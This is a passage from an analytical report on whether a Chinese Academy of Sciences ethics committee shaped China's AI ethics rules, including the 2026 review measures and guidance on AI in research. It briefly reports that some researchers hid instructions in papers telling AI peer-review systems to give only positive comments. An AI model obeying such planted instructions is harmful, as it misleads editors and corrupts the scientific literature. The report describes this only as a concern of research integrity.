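AI was one of several topics at the committee's 2019 symposium. It came up again at the first international symposium, held in Shanghai on 14 October 2024 and organised by the academy's Institutes of Science and Development and its Shanghai branch, according to CASAD's *2024 Science and Technology International Ethics Symposium Held in Shanghai* (2024). Hu Haiyan did not tell Yang (杨) and Wu (武) which points about AI the participants had agreed on. Hu thought that each country needs rules suited to its stage of development, and that China should speak for other developing countries as well as itself. That view is so general that its influence on a regulation would be hard to trace.

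Hu was more specific about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model that had appeared in the months before the March 2025 interview. Hu found it convenient but worrying, and thought its use in scientific writing should have ethical limits. As a university teacher, Hu feared that graduate students would use it to write their theses, while the students saw it as a handy tool. Developers and users may also want different things from it. Hu concluded that governance has to involve negotiation among all these groups, and that universities and institutes need strict ethics review.

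At the Beijing symposium on 26 September 2025, Hu said that the technology for detecting AI text lagged behind the technology for generating it, so ordinary plagiarism checks were becoming less effective, according to CASAD. Mei Hong said that AI makes old forms of misconduct worse because it makes fraud quick and cheap, and its output is so well organised and grammatical that fakes are hard to spot.

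Mei also raised some newer problems, including whether a model can be an author and whether a researcher who publishes a fact invented by a model has made an honest mistake or committed misconduct. Some researchers had begun to hide instructions in their papers telling any AI system used in peer review to give only positive comments. Tan Tieniu, an academician and the Party secretary of Nanjing University, was more concerned that, in the long term, false AI-generated content could spread unnoticed through the scientific literature.

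The remedies were much vaguer than the problems and contained little that an official could have copied into a regulation. Mei wanted more case studies, training in ethics and AI skills, and a governance system based on international consensus. Tan wanted to combine management with technology, rules with education, and domestic action with foreign cooperation.

The second international symposium was due in Haikou in November 2026, but as of early December there was no public report that it had happened. The report may just be late, since CASAD posted its English notice of the Shanghai meeting two months afterward.

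The committee's research projects might have dealt with AI in more detail. One known title is about the ethics of digital technology, which could well include AI, but no consultation report on AI ethics has been found. Hu has been leading a consultation project for the Divisions since 2024, but it is about training leading scientists and engineers for the defence industry.

### Norms and guidelines from other expert committees

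The National New Generation AI Governance Committee, the expert body that had published AI principles in June 2019, issued China's Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence on 25 September 2021 and is responsible for interpreting them. According to the science ministry's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), the drafting involved research and a round of consultation. The ministry did not name the people consulted, so an academician could have commented, but nothing connects the text to the Divisions' committee.

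The Norms consist of six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Under them, people must be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and shut the system down. They also require that humans always bear final responsibility, which partly answers the question Mei asked four years later about who is to blame for a model's errors. The Norms invite research institutes and learned societies to write more detailed rules of their own, but there is no sign that the Divisions' committee did so for AI.

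The National Committee's AI sub-committee has written guidelines for particular technologies. In a notice of 2 February 2024, the science ministry credited it with guidelines on brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a device. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* are not binding. They distinguish devices that treat disabilities from those that enhance healthy people, and urge more caution about enhancement because it could increase social inequality.

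The sub-committee also organised the drafting of guidelines on automated driving, which the ministry released on 23 July 2025. 刘 (2025), in *事关驾驶自动化技术!科技部重磅发布*, explains how they assign responsibility at each level of automation. A human driver is normally responsible when the car only assists with driving. At intermediate levels, the user or the system may be responsible, depending on the situation. With full automation, the system is mainly responsible, but the authorities must be able to trace that responsibility to a person or an organisation. Gong Ke, a member of the sub-committee, told Wang (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, that developers must take the public's values into account.

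Hu mentioned both technologies in the March 2025 interview as examples of products whose regulation deserved more research. The guidelines on brain-computer interfaces were already a year old by then. The driving guidelines came out four months later, but Hu had not suggested what they should contain, and the sub-committee was probably already working on them.

The closest match in subject is human-animal chimeras, which is outside AI. The ministry released guidelines on chimeras from the life-sciences sub-committee on the same day as the brain-computer guidelines, and the Divisions' committee has also commissioned research on the subject. It is unclear whether that research came before the guidelines or contributed to them.

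### The AI ethics measures of 2026

China's most important AI ethics rules so far are the Measures for Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial) (人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) posted the draft for public comment in August 2025 under a slightly different title, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

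The press was discussing the draft by October. 朱 (2025), in *人工智能时代的科技伦理*, singled out Article 9, on ethics committees within institutions, and Article 15, on what those committees should check. 朱, a legal scholar at Tongji University, saw them as a way to build ethics into both the organisation and every stage of an AI system's life. 朱 also suggested that ethics rules might eventually cover individual users, such as people who become addicted to AI or use it to imitate dead relatives. The final version did not include this idea.

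Ten bodies issued the final measures in a notice dated 20 March 2026, which appears in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026). The ministry announced them in early April. The measures impose duties on institutions, and the authorities can punish violations under other laws, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "guideline".

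| | Draft, August 2025 | Final version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bodies | 11, including CAS | 10, including CAS; the education ministry joined, while the culture ministry and the financial regulator dropped out |
| General principles (Article 3) | Included intellectual property and accountability, but not privacy | Added privacy and removed the other two |
| Ethics committees (Article 9) | Required of institutions with the means to set one up | Required in line with the 2023 Measures |
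| Risk assessment (Article 12) | Covered intended use, misuse and abuse | Covers expected use, with added monitoring and early warning |
| Points to check (Article 15) | Five, without a separate point on privacy | Six, beginning with human wellbeing and ending with privacy |

The Beijing symposium took place between the two versions, so it could in theory have influenced the changes. But none of the changes concerns fake papers, authorship or the manipulation of peer review. The closest connection is a written promise in Article 12 that project leaders will respect both AI ethics and research integrity, which was already in the August draft.

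Mei also called for more education, and the measures support AI ethics courses and training. But that provision was in the draft too, and almost everyone recommends such education. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) finds the six points to check broadly similar to the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to the European Union's AI Act. Even if the academicians had proposed the same six points, the drafters could have found them elsewhere.

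In its explanation of the measures, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's science and technology department traces them to the 2022 Opinions, the 2023 Measures and a Party meeting of July 2024. It gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of the risks that made new rules necessary, and does not mention the Divisions' committee. This omission is only weak evidence that the committee had no influence, because the ministry was explaining the rules to the companies that must follow them and had no particular reason to list its advisers.

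CAS's signature on the AI measures is weak evidence of its ethics committee's influence, as is its signature on the 2023 Measures. The industry ministry had the leading role and has kept it. In May 2026 it launched a pilot programme for AI ethics review in provinces with national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### People with a foot in both camps

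Zeng Yi is the most obvious personal link between CAS and the AI rules. He is a professor at the academy's Institute of Automation, and RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as a member of both the AI sub-committee and the governance committee that issued the 2021 Norms. The profile does not mention any post in the Academic Divisions, and working at a CAS institute does not put him on the Divisions' ethics committee. His membership of the two AI bodies is therefore evidence that CAS researchers have helped to shape AI policy, but not that the Divisions' committee has.

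CAS institutes have contributed to AI ethics without going through the Divisions. In May 2019 the Institute of Automation and the Institute of Computing Technology joined Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in publishing the Beijing AI Principles, 15 principles for research, use and governance. CAS expertise in a later AI rule could therefore have come from the institutes, and crediting the Divisions would require ruling that out.

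The Divisions' committee has some links to the national system. One is Zhai Xiaomei, but Zhai works on medical ethics, so Mei Hong is a more promising link for AI. According to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026), the national ethics society that Mei now leads also plans to foster academic integrity, which was Mei's subject at the 2025 symposium.

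The society was founded eight months after the AI measures came out, so it can only affect what follows them. The measures give it a way to do so by allowing learned societies to write detailed AI ethics guidance for their own fields. At the society's first annual conference, the economist Jiang Xiaojuan complained that ethical principles were hard to apply because they lacked specific standards of measurement, as 刘 (2026) reported in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*. If the society writes such standards, they may include some of what Mei said in 2025, but Mei would then be acting as the society's president and not for the Divisions.

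### Rules for scientists who use AI

The committee would be more likely to have influenced guidance on the use of AI in research, since that was the topic of its 2025 symposium. The CAS research integrity committee issued such guidance, *关于在科研活动中规范使用人工智能技术的诚信提醒* (2024), on 10 September 2024. The guidance does not mention the Divisions' committee.

The notice has eight reminders for the academy's staff and students. Staff and students may use AI to follow the literature, polish their prose or analyse data, but must check the results and declare how they used the tool, including its name and version. They should not present AI-generated data as experimental data or have AI write a whole paper. Reviewers should not write their reports with AI or upload the papers they are reviewing to unapproved platforms.

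All this came a year before the Beijing symposium and six months before Hu's remarks on DeepSeek, so the academy had already dealt with several of the problems that the academicians later discussed. They may have helped informally with the notice, but given the dates, it is more likely that the symposium built on existing guidance. The notice does not cover Mei's example of hidden instructions to AI reviewers, which was a newer trick.

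A later guideline fits the timing better. In December 2025, about ten weeks after the symposium, a research integrity conference in Beijing released version 3.0 of a guideline on AI-generated content in academic publishing. Under the guideline, researchers may use AI to collect and sort references but must check every citation by hand, according to CASAD's *Academics Address Risks of AI Misuse* (2025). It covers the same subject as the symposium, and the Divisions reported the conference on their website under "Member Activities". But it came from a different conference, and the version number implies that the work had started earlier.

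Other institutions have been writing their own rules. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which is independent of CAS, published trial rules on AI-assisted research in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *中国社科院学术伦理审查委员会揭牌* (2026). It also launched a committee to review the ethics of academic work.

### Competing advice

The government had plenty of other advice on AI ethics. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded a study by 刘, 杨 and 高 (2021), *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, through two consultation projects, one on ethics in engineering and the other on the safety of new AI. The study is a published analysis of AI regulation with named funding and recommendations, roughly the kind of work one would hope to find from the Divisions' committee.

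刘 and colleagues proposed national, industry and research-institution ethics committees, whose members would represent technology, business, law and social groups. They also warned that strict rules could discourage small companies from innovating, and suggested "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new products under lighter rules while the authorities monitor the risks.

The later rules resemble some of what is in the engineering academy's study. They include mixed ethics committees, and the 2026 measures also promise support for small companies. The 2026 pilot programme similarly starts in selected places, though it tests the review system rather than companies' products. The study matches the AI rules better than anything the Divisions' committee is known to have produced.

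Still, no official source acknowledges that the drafters used the study, and many of its ideas were common in other countries. The notice for the 2023 Measures lists both CAS and the engineering academy as issuers, but only CAS signed the AI measures. CAS has published less advice on AI than the engineering academy, so the signatures may not show whose advice the government took.
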